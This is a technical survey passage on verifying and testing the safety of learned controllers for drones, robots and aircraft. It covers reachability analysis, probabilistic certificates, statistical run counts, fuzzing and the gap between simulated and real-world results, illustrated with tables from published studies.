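Faster methods find only part of the unsafe region. The survey compares several of them on two aircraft tasks, collision avoidance (VCAS) and joining a formation (Dubin's rejoin).

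| Task | Method | Unsafe region covered | Error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0 | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0 | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0 | 656 |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

PREMAP relies on output bounds. Marzari and co-workers developed ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe, which also use samples, so they are faster but give no strict proof. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, all three methods cover about 76 percent of the unsafe region. If 4 percent of the inputs were unsafe, the reported volume would be about 3 percent. This volume is only a lower bound. As with a count of states, a reader also needs the upper bound, which includes the undecided inputs.

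These benchmarks cover single decisions with sensor noise. For whole trajectories, the survey found no standard benchmarks at all.

### A single-decision check on a robot

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, tested how such a check relates to actual collisions. They trained policies to drive a small robot past eight cylinders in a 10 × 10 metre arena. After training, they calculated the range of actions each policy might take if every input were wrong by up to 0.01. They then simulated nine actions, at the extremes and midpoints of that range, for one control interval. A state passed if none of the nine led to a collision.

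The bounds on the actions are rigorous, but He and colleagues say that the collision check is "not a formal proof of closed-loop safety". The check covers only observation noise and extends one interval ahead.

| Training method | Collisions | States that passed |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 1.7% | 99.1% |
| RCPO | 4.0% | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | 12.0% | 95.6% |
| TD3 | 15.0% | 98.4% |
| CVaR-CPO | 24.0% | 94.1% |
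| SAC-Lagrangian | 36.0% | 94.3% |

TD3, which has no safety constraint, crashed almost four times as often as RCPO but had a higher pass rate. Even in the runs of the paper's own policy that ended in a collision, 94.4 percent of the states passed the check. This is to be expected, since the check covers only the next interval and a robot that eventually crashes spends most of the run clear of obstacles.

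The team then ran their policy 500 times on a real robot, a Clearpath Jackal. The collision rate rose from 1.7 to 8.0 percent, while the pass rate barely moved, from 99.1 to 99.2 percent. The check still revealed a problem that the usual training measure, average safety cost, missed. RCPO had a lower average safety cost than the team's policy (1.17 against 1.52) but crashed more often and had a lower pass rate. However, a pass rate of 99 percent does not mean that 99 percent of the states are safe to start from.

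### Pushing a set of states forward

*Reachability analysis* checks whole trajectories. It starts with a set of states, calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats this for each step. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, every trajectory from the starting set is safe up to the last step calculated.

Suppose a drone flies along a corridor with walls 2 metres either side of the centre line. Its offset from the centre is x, the controller pushes it back by a fifth of the offset, and a gust w of at most b metres moves it sideways:

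x′ = x + u + w, where u = −0.2x.

If the drone is within r metres of the centre, then one step later it is within

r′ = 0.8r + b.

The controller shrinks the set by a fifth and the noise widens it by b. A cruder calculation first works out that u lies between −0.2r and 0.2r, then adds the ranges of x, u and w:

r′ = r + 0.2r + b = 1.2r + b.

This bound is still valid, but it doesn't account for the push always being towards the centre. The table shows r for a drone that starts within 1 metre of the centre.

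| Step | Exact, no gusts | Exact, gusts up to 0.3 | Exact, gusts up to 0.5 | Crude, no gusts | Crude, gusts up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 1.44 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.24 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 2.82 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 1.30 | 1.89 | 2.07 | 3.68 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.34 | 2.01 | 2.49 | 4.72 |

With gusts of up to 0.3 metres, the exact set never grows beyond 1.5 metres, because 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.5. The drone can therefore never hit a wall, but the crude set reaches the walls after two steps, and after four steps even in still air.

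With gusts of up to 0.5 metres, the exact set reaches the walls at step 5, so a crash is possible. A crash by then requires five consecutive gusts of almost maximum strength in the same direction. If gusts are independent and every strength within the limits is equally likely, a drone that starts 1 metre off centre has about a three in a trillion chance of hitting a wall in those five steps. An overlap can come from loose bounds or from very rare gusts, so it does not show that the risk is above 5 percent.

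Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula for linear systems with bounded noise. If each step multiplies the state by T, the state after t steps is

Tᵗs₀ + Tᵗ⁻¹w₀ + … + Twₜ₋₂ + wₜ₋₁

so the noise from every earlier step is still present, shrunk or magnified by the steps since. They print the formula with a single w for all the steps. This gives the right width for the corridor, but it can be too narrow if T is negative, when alternating gusts do the most damage.

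They also show how to turn an overlap into a probability. The chance of being in the forbidden part of a set is at most that part's volume times the highest probability density anywhere in the set. If the drone is equally likely to start anywhere within 1 metre of the centre, the probability density of its position at step 5 is at most 1 / (2 × 0.8⁵) ≈ 1.53 per metre. The overlap totals 0.017 metres across both walls, so the chance of being past a wall at step 5 is at most 2.6 percent. This is an average over starting positions, so it doesn't bound the risk from any particular one. Xiong and Jagannathan handled systems with more than 800 dimensions, but they verified simple linear controllers that safeguard a neural network, not the network itself.

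For neural networks, the sets are usually boxes, and the crude calculation corresponds to passing intervals through the network one layer at a time. A widely used alternative, CROWN, bounds each output by linear functions of the inputs. In the corridor, it would keep the relation u = −0.2x and recover the exact set. In a real network, the bounds are still too wide because the network is nonlinear.

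In still air, splitting the starting positions into ten pieces also tightens the crude method's bound on the offset after four steps, from 2.07 metres to 0.58. With gusts of up to 0.3 metres, the bound with ten pieces is still 2.19 metres, because the gusts widen each piece again at every step. Noise therefore makes the bound looser as well as adding real uncertainty.

The calculation can also run backwards from the forbidden states, which is how Gupta and Hwang separate safe from unsafe starting states. They allow for errors in their model of the motion by letting an imaginary opponent choose the error, within known limits, at every moment. A starting state is unsafe if any sequence of these errors leads from it to a forbidden state, however unlikely that sequence is, and safe otherwise. The method can represent sets of any shape, which avoids the looseness of boxes.

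### Training controllers that are easier to verify

When loose bounds prevent a proof, one remedy is to train a controller for which the bounds are tight. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) began with a controller trained by an ordinary safe learning method and divided its starting region into cells. They calculated which states could be reached from each cell in one step, retrained the controller on the cells whose reachable states overlapped with forbidden ones, then repeated this for two steps, three steps and so on. They kept cells that had come close to a violation in the training data so that training for later steps would not undo progress on earlier ones. For cells that still lacked a proof, they trained separate controllers, and the drone's starting state determines which one it uses.

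Their hardest task was a 3D quadrotor with 12 state variables and five obstacles. They compared their controller with five others and simulated flights from ten million sampled starting states.

| Controller | Steps proved safe from every start | Starting region proved safe for 15 steps | Sampled starts safe for 15 steps | Sampled starts safe for 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 3 | 0% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
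| PPO-PID | 3 | 0% | 89.4% | 88.3% |
| CAP | 4 | 0% | 63.6% | 59.2% |
| MBPPO | 1 | 41.1% | 75.4% | 73.1% |
| RESPO | 1 | 0% | 65.7% | 21.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model contains no noise. The same action in the same state always has the same result, and the controller senses the state perfectly. The proof is about a neural network that approximates the drone's motion. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 15 steps are 0.3 seconds of flight. The evidence for the full 10 seconds comes from sampling.

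The systems in the table have no noise, so one simulated flight settles whether its starting state is safe. Comparing the simulations with the proofs shows that loose bounds can leave even a mostly safe region entirely unproved. PPO-PID was safe for 15 steps from 89 percent of the sampled starts, yet the verifier could not prove any part of the region safe. On a 2D quadrotor with fixed obstacles, CAP was safe for 50 steps from 99.5 percent of the samples, and the verifier again proved none of the region safe.

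A single controller trained by Wu and colleagues was provably safe for 15 steps from 74.7 percent of the quadrotor's starting region, and the rest of the region needed the extra controllers. In lane following, one of the five tasks, the longer proof came with a lower reward. The new controller was proved safe for 80 steps and earned 214, while the others were proved safe for at most 8 steps and the best of them earned 383.

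In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) included the size of the reachable sets in the training loss. They trained two controllers for a simple wheeled vehicle, one with a large penalty on the volume of the sets and the other with a small one. The controllers behaved almost identically in simulation, but CROWN's bounds were much tighter for the one trained with the large penalty. In a task with obstacles, the simulated paths of a simpler controller avoided every obstacle, but its bounds overlapped with one of them, so the controller was not proved safe. For a neural network trained with the same method, both the simulated paths and the bounds avoided the obstacles.

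Chaudhury and colleagues also obtained a proof that holds for unlimited time. They added another penalty that encouraged the reachable sets to stop moving near the goal. The set at step 23 then lay entirely inside the set at step 22, so a vehicle in the step 22 set can never leave it. Gusts would make this harder to achieve. In the corridor, a set with half-width r holds the drone forever only if 0.8r + b ≤ r, so r must be at least 5b. The crude bound gives 1.2r + b, which is always larger than r, so it can never confirm that the drone stays inside.

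The largest system in the 2025 paper was a quadrotor with six state variables. It consisted of three double integrators, like the drone benchmark, with drag and some coupling between the directions. Its reachable sets avoided two obstacles for 20 steps of 0.4 seconds, or 8 seconds. That is far longer than the 0.3 seconds for the 12-variable quadrotor, in a similar number of steps. The starting position was uncertain, but this model had no process noise either.

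### Certificates that bound the risk

Reachable sets treat noise as a worst case. A *supermartingale certificate* instead limits the probability of a violation, with no time limit. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. The certificate is a function V that assigns a number to each state, roughly a measure of danger. For a required probability p, Žikelić and colleagues set four conditions:

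- V(x) ≥ 0 in every state
- V(x) ≤ 1 in every permitted starting state
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every forbidden state
- outside the goal, wherever V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V one step later is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

With p = 0.95, V starts at 1 or less and tends to fall at every step, but it has to reach 20 before a crash can happen.

To derive the bound, let M = 1/(1 − p) and stop the flight at the first step τ when the drone reaches the goal or V reaches M. Until then, V falls by at least ε per step on average, so after n steps

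E[V] ≤ V(x₀) − ε × E[min(n, τ)]

where E stands for the expected value. V is never negative, and it is at least M in every flight that stopped because V reached M. Therefore

M × P(V reaches M within n steps) ≤ E[V] ≤ V(x₀)

and, dividing by M,

P(V reaches M within n steps) ≤ V(x₀) × (1 − p) ≤ 1 − p.

The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the bound holds for flights of any length. A drone cannot enter a forbidden state without V reaching M, so the probability that it ever enters one is at most 1 − p. Since E[V] cannot be negative, the first inequality also limits the expected number of steps to at most V(x₀)/ε. The flight therefore ends, and the drone reaches the goal safely with probability at least p. If the drone only has to avoid forbidden states, ε can be zero.

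The same argument works from any state where V is below M, so the risk from x is at most V(x) × (1 − p). With p = 0.95, a state with V = 0.2 has a risk of at most 1 percent. A state with V = 3 has a risk of at most 15 percent, so its risk could be above or below 5 percent. The states with V ≤ 1 are therefore proved safe, and the others are undecided. The method cannot prove a probability of 1 when there are forbidden states, because 1/(1 − p) would then be infinite.

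An invented example shows how the proved region can change with the wind. At each step, a drone moves one unit towards a wall with probability q and one unit away with probability 1 − q, with no limit on its distance from the wall. From d units away, its exact chance of ever hitting the wall is (q / (1 − q))ᵈ. The certificate is V = 20 × 0.5ᵈ, which equals 20 at the wall. Its expected value after one step is V × (0.5 + 1.5q), so V does not rise on average if q is at most one third.

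| Chance q of moving towards the wall | Distances that are safe (risk at most 5%) | Distances proved safe by V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3 or more | 5 or more |
| 0.30 | 4 or more | 5 or more |
| 0.35 | 5 or more | None |

When q rises from 0.20 to 0.30, a distance of 3 becomes unsafe, but the proved region stays the same. At 0.35, the only further distance to become unsafe is 4, but the proof fails everywhere. A different certificate, 20 × 0.54ᵈ, would prove that every distance of 5 or more is safe. A sudden loss of proof as the noise grows may therefore be due more to the certificate than to the controller.

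### Finding a certificate

Žikelić and colleagues use a neural network as V and train it in a loop. A learner adjusts V, and usually the controller too, to meet the conditions. A verifier then checks the conditions at the points of a grid, and any points that violate them become new training data. If the loop runs out of time, it returns "Unknown", which doesn't mean that the controller is unsafe.

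V could violate its conditions between grid points, so the verifier requires a margin at each one. The margin is the grid spacing multiplied by a constant that reflects how steeply V, the controller and the system can change. A stricter safety requirement makes V steeper, and a steeper V needs a finer grid. If the nearest forbidden state is 1 unit from a starting state, V has to rise by 19 over that distance for p = 0.95, and by 999,999 for p = 0.999999.

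Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the logarithm of V instead, which has to rise by only about 3.0 and 13.8 in these two cases. They also calculate tighter limits on how steep a network can be. For one small network, their limit is 4 instead of the earlier method's 10, so the verifier could use a much coarser grid.

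They tested both changes on four tasks with two state variables and random noise. On a pendulum task, their version of the earlier method took about 12 minutes to verify a probability of 0.8, and failed at 0.9 and above. The new method verified 0.999999 in a little over two minutes, and reached the same probability on all four tasks. Žikelić and colleagues had verified probabilities between 0.90 and 0.93 on three similar tasks. The improvement came from better bounds, a better form of certificate and the changes that the learner makes to the controller, not from less noise.

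Verification can also fail because of the controller. Žikelić and colleagues looked for certificates for three briefly trained controllers without changing them, and found none. When the loop could change the controllers too, it verified 96.7 percent for one and 80.9 percent for another, but still failed for the pendulum. The first result alone could not show whether the original controllers were unsafe or merely hard to verify.

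These results come from problems with two state variables, and the grids grow quickly as variables are added. The noise must also have a known distribution, and Badings and colleagues assume that it has a maximum size. Kong and colleagues' training method covers noise that acts continuously instead of once per step, which is closer to real wind. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) also covers continuous noise. It certifies a given controller and can include a requirement that the system stay in the goal region after reaching it.

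A certificate applies only to the dynamics and noise used to check it, as the jump from q = 0.30 to 0.35 illustrates. *VeRecycle* (2025) looks for parts of a guarantee that still hold when the system's dynamics change. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) monitors certificates while the system runs. It covers 16 existing pairs of fixed controllers and certificates at three disturbance strengths. In the collision-avoidance task, these correspond to peak slip probabilities of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.50.

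### When the dynamics are unknown

Both reachable sets and certificates need a model of the system. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) learn the model from data and measure its prediction errors on test runs. They calibrate a margin for each time step so that, with 90 percent probability, a real trajectory stays within the margins around the predicted path at every step. The margins cover both model error and randomness in the system. A new starting state passes if the predicted path, widened by the margins, avoids the forbidden states.

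The method was tested on seven control tasks, including balancing a pole, following a lane and flying 2D and 3D quadrotors. In the pole task, its controller kept a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while none of the five competing methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. On the quadrotors, two competing methods had guarantees about as long, but only because their controllers had learned to keep the drones almost stationary.

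If a share v of N starting states passes, the guaranteed probability of safety is

(v − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

where α is the chance that a trajectory leaves the margins and δ allows for the limited number of starting states. Ma and colleagues used α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000. Even if every start passes, the formula gives only

(1 − 0.030) × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83.

No controller, however safe, could have met the drone benchmark's threshold of 0.95 with these settings. With α = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, a guarantee of 0.95 would be possible with about 6,100 starting states if all of them passed. This guarantee would apply to a randomly chosen starting state, so a small group of unsafe states could still go unnoticed.

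## Estimating the risk from simulations and test flights

Model checking, reachable sets and certificates all need a model of how the machine moves. Someone who has only a simulator or a real drone can instead run the controller many times and count the failures. How well this count estimates the risk depends on the number of runs, the starting states and the wind during the runs.

### How many runs a claim needs

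Suppose a controller fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 percent, 299 runs all succeed with probability

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

and if p is higher, a clean record is even less likely. A clean record of 299 runs therefore supports a failure rate below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. For other failure rates, the number of runs is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

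Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, give the general formula for a test with k failures in n runs. The upper bound on the failure rate is the value of ε that solves

Σ C(n, j) εʲ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed from j = 0 to k.

This is the same kind of calculation as the one for single transition probabilities in the drone model, applied to whole flights.

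| Failures seen | Runs needed to support a rate below 5% | Runs needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance and keep the controller unchanged during the test. If engineers adjust a controller after each failure and start a new test, every attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If ten successive controllers each fail in 1 percent of runs, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one completes 299 runs without a failure.

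The bound on the failure rate also holds only for the mix of starting states and noise in the test. Suppose the controller always crashes in strong wind and never crashes otherwise, and strong wind occurs in 0.5 percent of the runs. Its failure rate in the test is 0.5 percent, so a claim of "below 1 percent" is correct. But at a site where the wind is always strong, every flight would crash.

### Average risk and the risk from a single state

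A low average risk is weak evidence about any particular starting state. In the drone benchmark, the controller for the strongest wind had 775 avoidable unsafe states out of 25,517. Suppose flights from each of these states have a 6 percent risk of crashing and all other states are safe. If flights start in all states equally often, the average risk is 0.18 percent, and the controller has a 58 percent chance of passing the 299-run test. The controller for the next-strongest wind had 15 avoidable unsafe states. Even if every flight from those 15 crashed, this controller would still pass 84 percent of the time, provided the other states were safe.

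An average risk does limit how many flights can start in an unsafe state. If the average is below 1 percent, fewer than 20 percent of flights start in one, by the same reasoning as the earlier limit on flights that enter an unsafe state.

If each state is tested separately, showing with 95 percent confidence that a state's risk is below 5 percent takes at least 59 runs without a crash, or 1.5 million runs for the whole drone model. Each state with a risk just above 5 percent still has almost a 5 percent chance of passing. To be 95 percent confident in all the verdicts together, the tester can divide the permitted error of 0.05 by the number of states, which raises the requirement to 257 crash-free runs per state and 6.6 million in total. Many safe states would fail such a test. A state with a 2 percent risk gets through 59 runs without a crash only 30 percent of the time, so clearing it usually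 takes a longer test that allows some crashes.

Testers can use fewer runs by dividing the starting states into groups, for example by distance from a wall and by speed. With 20 groups, 117 clean runs per group, or 2,340 in total, support the claim that the average risk is below 5 percent in every group at once. A group can still contain a few bad states that go unnoticed, so testers should group states by the factors they expect to cause crashes.

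### Searching for failures

Random testing draws starting states from a fixed distribution and estimates the failure rate. *Search-based testing* steers tests towards conditions that seem dangerous. *Fuzzing*, a related method, generates many test inputs, often by altering earlier ones. Both can find some failures much sooner than random testing would, but the share of their tests that fail is not an estimate of the risk in normal use.

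*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzing methods with random testing on three simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain Car), walking on two legs (Bipedal Walker) and driving in traffic (CARLA). The team first estimated each agent's failure rate from 1,000 random configurations. They then gave each method 12 hours per task and repeated every experiment five times.

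| Share of tests that found a distinct crash | Mountain Car | Bipedal Walker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimate of the failure rate | 1.1% | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| Random testing | 0.91% | 1.81% | 6.61% |
| MDPFuzz | 1.31% | 3.32% | 15.19% |
| QDFuzz | 1.20% | 5.56% | 9.02% |
| CureFuzz | 1.21% | 1.14% | 6.33% |
| G-Model | 0.49% | 1.04% | 7.92% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1.21% | 1.32% | 3.81% |

All results in a column are for the same agent, so the differences come from the testing methods. Random testing gives results close to the earlier estimate, while the fuzzers' results range from about half that estimate to more than three times it.

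MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task, including 11,945 on Bipedal Walker, where random testing found 8,026. Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks because it needs no time to choose the next test. A high count can consist of many versions of the same crash. On CARLA, MDPFuzz's crashes fell into only 2 groups of similar behaviour, while random testing's fell into about 6 and G-Model's into about 10. The methods rarely found crashes from the same starting conditions, so a tester can find more weaknesses by using several.

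Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a separately trained policy completed the task from the same starting conditions. This test has the same weaknesses as the other rough tests of whether a crash was avoidable.

Many fuzzers use low reward to guide their search, which doesn't help when an agent earns high reward until just before it fails. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) instead ask the tester to name the hardest starting conditions, such as a high initial speed. Their method, PRT, tries these first, then places further tests in the largest gaps between earlier ones. They evaluated it on four agents that rarely failed, measuring the average number of tests before the first failure.

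| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random testing | PRT | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 492 | 63 | 2,341 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 533 | 70 | 616 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 2,177 | 444 | 96 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 1,261 | 525 | 1,268 |

In Cart Pole, every successful run earns the same reward, so the reward could not guide MDPFuzz toward failures. In Mountain Car, MDPFuzz needed fewer tests than PRT because low-reward starting states surround the failures and the tester's guess about the hardest starting states was slightly wrong.

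The number of tests a search such as PRT takes to find a failure can't be used to estimate the failure rate. With random testing, the average wait for a failure is 1/p tests, where p is the probability that a test fails. For Cart Pole, that is 100,000 / 226, or about 442 tests, fairly close to the 492 that Lin and colleagues observed. Applying the same formula to PRT's 63 tests would give a failure rate of 1.6 percent, seven times the true rate.

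Lin and colleagues ran every test with the same random seed, so each starting state had only one possible outcome. In gusty wind, a starting state that passes one test may fail the next, and a search that tests it only once would miss the failure.

*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) combines model checking with a search for violations. The researchers group the states in recorded runs into a small graph and check it with the model checker Storm. They then search from the states with the highest estimated risk, altering states that resemble the recorded data so that they resemble it less. Storm found 5 to 11 violations per task. With a budget of 100 runs, the search found 94 in a maze and 86 in a navigation task.

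The 94 and 86 percent figures are not crash rates, because the search starts from the riskiest states it can find and may change the state during a run, perhaps to one the agent would never reach. It also records a violation when a learned estimate of risk exceeds a threshold, even if the agent then hits nothing.

The graph also had weaknesses, matching the policy's action in only 51 percent of its abstract states in the maze. When Le and colleagues added a shield that switches to a safer policy, Storm found no violations in either task, but the search still found 63 in one and 57 in the other. A search is therefore a useful way to look for violations that the model leaves out.

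A search may also find failures that exist only in the simulator. In *GARL*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested simulated drones that land on a marker, varying the weather and lighting and steering moving objects into the drones' path. They then reproduced in real flights most of the types of violation that the search had found.

### Statistical checks on trained policies

*Statistical model checking* tests a policy on randomly drawn simulations until the results support a chosen limit on the failure rate. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) makes this check part of training. Its algorithm optimises a neural network on a set of scenarios, then tests it on new ones. If the network fails on any of these, the algorithm adds them to the set and trains again. It stops when the check finds no failures.

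Curcio and colleagues set both the permitted failure rate and the permitted chance that the check accepts a bad policy to 1 percent. The simple bound would require 459 runs without a failure, and they report using well over 1,000. They write that their walking humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state", but the certificate allows for falls in up to 1 percent of scenarios. The algorithm may also run the check several times, with the same 1 percent permitted error each time. With ten checks, the chance of accepting a bad policy could approach 10 percent, so the overall confidence may be below the stated 99 percent.

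They first applied the check to 25 publicly available policies, trained with standard reinforcement learning for four walking tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The check covered only whether the policies avoided unsafe states such as a fall. Only 6 passed, and none of the 4 humanoid policies did. The results are passes and fails rather than violation rates, and a fail does not show that a policy's rate is above 1 percent. For example, a policy that falls on average once in 1,000 runs would have a 63 percent chance of failing a test of 1,000 runs.

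Curcio and colleagues quote an earlier benchmark of eight safe training methods on six tasks with a speed limit. Only 2 of the 48 results show no violations, and the others range up to an average of about 60 per run. These averages don't show what share of runs had a violation. An average of 20 could mean 20 violations in every run, or 200 in one run out of ten and none in the other nine.

Curcio and colleagues then trained new policies with Gaussian noise that had a standard deviation of 0.01. At every step, the noise changed each sensor reading by about 1 percent (observation noise) and each action by about 1 percent of its range (which acts as process noise). The new policies passed the check on all 12 tasks. On the four walking tasks, their guaranteed reward was 10 to 27 percent lower than without noise. The team did not test the standard or safe-trained policies with noise, so the study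 does not show how much their violation rates rise when noise is added.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) reports violation rates for safe-trained policies in simulated air missions. It tests each policy on 3,000 missions that always use the policy's recommended plan and another 3,000 that use plans drawn at random according to the policy's probabilities.

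| Policy | Violations with the recommended plan | Violations with randomly drawn plans |
|---|---|---|
| HardNet-PPO | 16 (0.5%) | 19 (0.6%) |
| PPO-Lag | 12 (0.4%) | 174 (5.8%) |
| FOCOPS | 12 (0.4%) | 87 (2.9%) |

Choosing plans at random hardly affects the safety of HardNet-PPO, which draws them only from a certified set, but it raises PPO-Lag's violation rate more than fourteenfold. A test should therefore run the policy exactly as it will run in use.

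The 3,000 missions cover 15 scenarios with 200 missions each, so the estimate for any one scenario is much less certain. Five violations in 200 missions are a rate of 2.5 percent, with an upper bound of 5.2 percent. A policy can also have a low violation rate because it avoids the task. A fourth policy, ASCPO, had failed to learn and deferred 95 percent of its missions when it followed its own recommendation. With randomly drawn plans, it broke a constraint in 18 percent of missions.

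### Pick-to-Learn on the drone benchmark

When data are scarce, setting some aside for testing leaves less for designing the controller. Pick-to-Learn uses all the data for both. It starts with a design set of one disturbance trajectory (the full sequence of gusts for one flight), computes a controller from it, and simulates that controller on all the other trajectories. If any simulated flight fails, the method adds a failed trajectory to the design set and computes a new controller. It stops when the controller succeeds on every trajectory outside the set.

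If the method has to pick only a few trajectories, the rest act as a successful test. With N trajectories besides the initial one, of which it picks k, the upper bound on the failure rate is the value of ε that solves

(δ / N) × Σ [C(m, k) / C(N, k)] × (1 − ε)^−(N − m) = 1, summed from m = k to N − 1

where δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. Paccagnan and colleagues set δ to 0.008 for the drone. With 50 trajectories, the formula guarantees a success rate of about 87 percent if the first controller never fails, and about 64 percent if the method has to pick seven more trajectories.

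Paccagnan and colleagues tested Pick-to-Learn on the reach-avoid task of Badings and colleagues' drone benchmark, using between 5 and 200 trajectories and repeating each test 100 times. With 50 trajectories, the average guaranteed success rate was above 64 percent for Pick-to-Learn and 38 percent for the abstraction method. The actual success rate, measured in 20,000 simulated flights, was also higher for Pick-to-Learn, especially with few trajectories. The paper shows the actual rates only in a plot and doesn't give exact figures.

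Both methods compute the controller from an interval MDP, so they differ mainly in how they use the data. Pick-to-Learn can use narrower intervals than the abstraction method because its guarantee comes from the simulated flights, not from the intervals. The narrower intervals make the controller less cautious about outcomes that are merely poorly sampled.

Pick-to-Learn also treats a whole flight as one sample, so its guarantee, unlike the abstraction method's, holds even when gusts within a flight are correlated. The experiment did not test this advantage because its gusts were independent.

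Both guarantees apply to a single starting point, so neither provides information about the benchmark's unsafe states. Even if all 50 trajectories were safe, the guarantee would be at most 87 percent, too low to show that a threshold of 0.95 is met. With 200 trajectories, the maximum is about 97 percent.

### From simulation to real machines

A bound from simulated runs applies to a real machine only if the simulator reproduces whatever makes the machine fail. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues tested this in *Case Study* (2020) with a small racing car that steers through a corridor by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. They trained 12 neural network controllers and tried to prove that each would keep the car at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. They succeeded for 10 controllers, then drove the real car 10 times with each of the 12.

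When most reflective surfaces were covered, 109 of the 120 runs ended without a crash, compared with only 72 when the surfaces were uncovered. The proofs assumed that every beam measured the correct distance, but a beam that bounces off a shiny surface makes the wall seem to disappear. One controller with a proof crashed in all 10 runs in the corridor with uncovered surfaces.

In the covered corridor, the two controllers without a proof completed 19 of 20 runs safely (95%), and the controllers with a proof completed 90 of 100 (90%). Whether a controller had a proof therefore did not predict whether it would crash.

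Adding the right fault to the simulator worked better. Ivanov and colleagues removed five random beams near the corner for four of the controllers. The simulated car was then safe in 24, 51, 75 and 83 percent of runs. With the same controllers, the real car was safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of 10 runs in the uncovered corridor. The simulation ranked the controllers in roughly the same order as the real runs, but the safety rates differed.

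Recent drone experiments report more flights, but most did not vary the wind. *OmniRisk* (2026) tested how often a drone could dodge thrown objects, with 50 trials for each object and location. The success rate was lowest with a foam basketball, at 86 percent indoors and 82 percent outdoors. The outdoor trials included 9 failures, so the true failure rate could be as high as 29 percent at 95 percent confidence. *Geometric Model Predictive Path Integral for Agile UAV Control* (2025) reports 42 flights past seven pylons without a collision, so the collision rate on that course is below 6.9 percent at the same confidence level.

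In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone avoided a slowly moving obstacle in all 10 real flights. With so few flights, the failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent (the 95 percent upper confidence bound). In simulation, the same policy succeeded in 64 of 100 runs among dense moving obstacles, so the real flights were probably an easier test.

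Experiments with wind often measure how far a drone drifts instead of how often it crashes. *Improving Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Robustness Using Robust Control in Aerial Robotics*, a 2025 paper, tested a hovering drone in sudden gusts of about 9 metres per second. The drone drifted by up to 1 metre with one controller and by about 0.3 metres with another. *WESPR* (2026) compares flight paths in wind from fans. A path planned to account for the wind reduced the largest deviation by up to 59 percent, and the ordinary path failed in a concentrated crosswind. These figures help set a safe distance from walls, but estimating a crash rate also requires knowing how often larger deviations occur.

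Few flight experiments from 2025 and 2026 report collisions or violations by wind level. *GustPilot* (2026) comes closest, testing two controllers on a drone that flew through gates in still air and in three arrangements of fans. It recorded how often the drone passed the gates and whether it hit them, but ran only ten trials per controller in each arrangement. The course also differed between tests, with six gates in still air but four in some of the windy tests, and one gate moved in the last arrangement. Differences between these tests would therefore not be due to wind alone.

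Simulations cover a wider range of wind conditions than test flights. *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026) reports crash rates for several learned policies at different wind speeds. The highest rate was 14 percent, at a mean wind speed of 4 metres per second, while no policy exceeded 12 percent at 12 metres per second. Crash rates therefore do not always rise with wind speed, and testing only in the strongest wind could miss the worst case.

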